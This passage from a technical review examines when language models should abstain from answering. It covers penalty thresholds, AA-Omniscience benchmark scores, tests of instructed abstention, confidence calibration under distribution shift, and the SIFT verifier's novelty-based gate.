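This is positive exactly when p > t, so the scheme is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. With a penalty of 1, the guesser's score falls to 36. But as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes of a similar rule, the incentive doesn't ensure that the model knows its true chance of being right.

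### Current models

The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests whether models avoid wrong answers to factual questions. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it, and abstaining leaves the score unchanged, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found in *AA-Omniscience* that general ability did not reliably predict a low rate of false answers.

On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 out of 100. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score implies that it answers about 22% incorrectly. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it answers about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly.

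Which of these two models is better depends on how much harm an error does. If their answers stayed the same, Fable 5.1 would score higher with a penalty of up to about half a point per wrong answer. With a penalty of 9 points, Fable 5.1 would score about −130, while Gemini 4 Carbon would stay above zero.

A model that knows more can also guess more. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But it attempted 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5, and the two models' net scores were level.

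Some current models rarely guess. Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not get right in the October version. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to abstain on facts it doesn't know, but not that it will notice a missing detail or a false premise.

### Abstaining at the right threshold

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is applying the threshold in its instructions. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

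Larger models respond more. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told four frontier models the threshold for answering, and the models abstained more as it rose. But according to Moon, at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

A model's wording is also a weak guide to its errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. Moon's small models also made little use of the confidence they stated, answering only about 6 percentage points more often when it was above the threshold than when it was below.

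Designers can measure a model's confidence and apply the threshold themselves. Moon used graded answers to convert P(True) into a probability of being correct, then accepted only answers with a probability above t. When the graded answers came from the same kinds of questions, this clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at t = 0.5. But when Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of trivia questions, it did worse than the instruction at t = 0.75. Confidence scores can therefore fail under a shift between sets of questions, just as they can under a shift between hospitals.

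### A verifier that abstains

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) applies a novelty score to a verifier instead of to the language model. SIFT checks whether a written chain of reasoning is faithful, meaning that the steps it describes actually produced the answer. It doesn't check whether the answer is right.

The verifier examines how the language model's internal values change from layer to layer and step to step. A separate gate estimates the density of the verifier's training examples around a new example, and withholds the verdict if it is too low. This avoids the problem of undisclosed training data, because the researchers know what they used to train the verifier.

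SIFT was tested on 14,996 reasoning traces based on 750 questions, with shifts such as rewording, translation and a change of language model. It abstained on 51% of the traces. The traces it kept were easier than average because its gate tends to accept traces similar to those the verifier has learned from. At 45% coverage, its verdicts were wrong on 20% of accepted traces, compared with 32% of all traces, which implies an error rate of about 42% on rejected traces.

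However, the verifier was more accurate on the least familiar traces than on the rest. Rejecting the 15% with the lowest density raised the error rate on the remaining traces from 32.1% to 33.5%, which implies that the verifier was wrong on only about 24% of the rejected ones.

Easier cases also complicate comparisons with other verifiers. After a change that should not matter, such as rewording, SIFT reversed 10% of its verdicts, while five other verifiers reversed 25% to 31%. But SIFT judged only the traces it accepted, while the others judged every trace. When SIFT and an ensemble of a simpler verifier both accepted 70% of traces, they did not differ significantly on a score that combines stability with sensitivity to real changes.

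Mohammad and colleagues attribute over 80% of the verifiers' instability to random differences between training runs rather than to distribution shift, but their breakdown supports this for only one of the six verifiers. For the other five, the share is 27% to 30%.

SIFT's threshold is guaranteed, with high probability, to keep the error rate on accepted traces at or below 25%. The guarantee is only approximate for a finite sample, and it doesn't cover a new kind of shift because it assumes that the traces used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as those the verifier will judge.

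### Does novelty add anything to confidence?

As under covariate shift, a novelty score can improve on a model's confidence only where that confidence is unreliable, as it was when Moon moved from TriviaQA to PopQA. Ren and colleagues found some benefit in combining novelty scores with confidence for summarization and translation, but their models were much smaller and more specialized than current ones. SIFT shows that a density gate can select easier cases, but it doesn't show that the gate selects them better than a good confidence score would.

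Measured confidence is therefore the better starting point for a general language model. It estimates whether the answer is right, which is what matters for abstention, and it can flag familiar questions about facts the model has not learned. A novelty score seems most promising as a check on the calibration of that confidence. Designers could compare a new question with the questions they used for calibration rather than with the model's training data, which they usually don't have.

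Researchers could test this directly by calibrating P(True) on questions from several sources and then having current models answer questions from other sources. They could compare confidence alone, novelty alone and a combination of the two, choosing the combination without any grades from the new sources. They should report the error rate at equal coverage, separately for unfamiliar questions, unanswerable ones and familiar questions about rare facts. The novelty score would be worth using if the combination made fewer errors than confidence alone on most of the new sources, but not if it mainly rejected unfamiliar questions that the model gets right.
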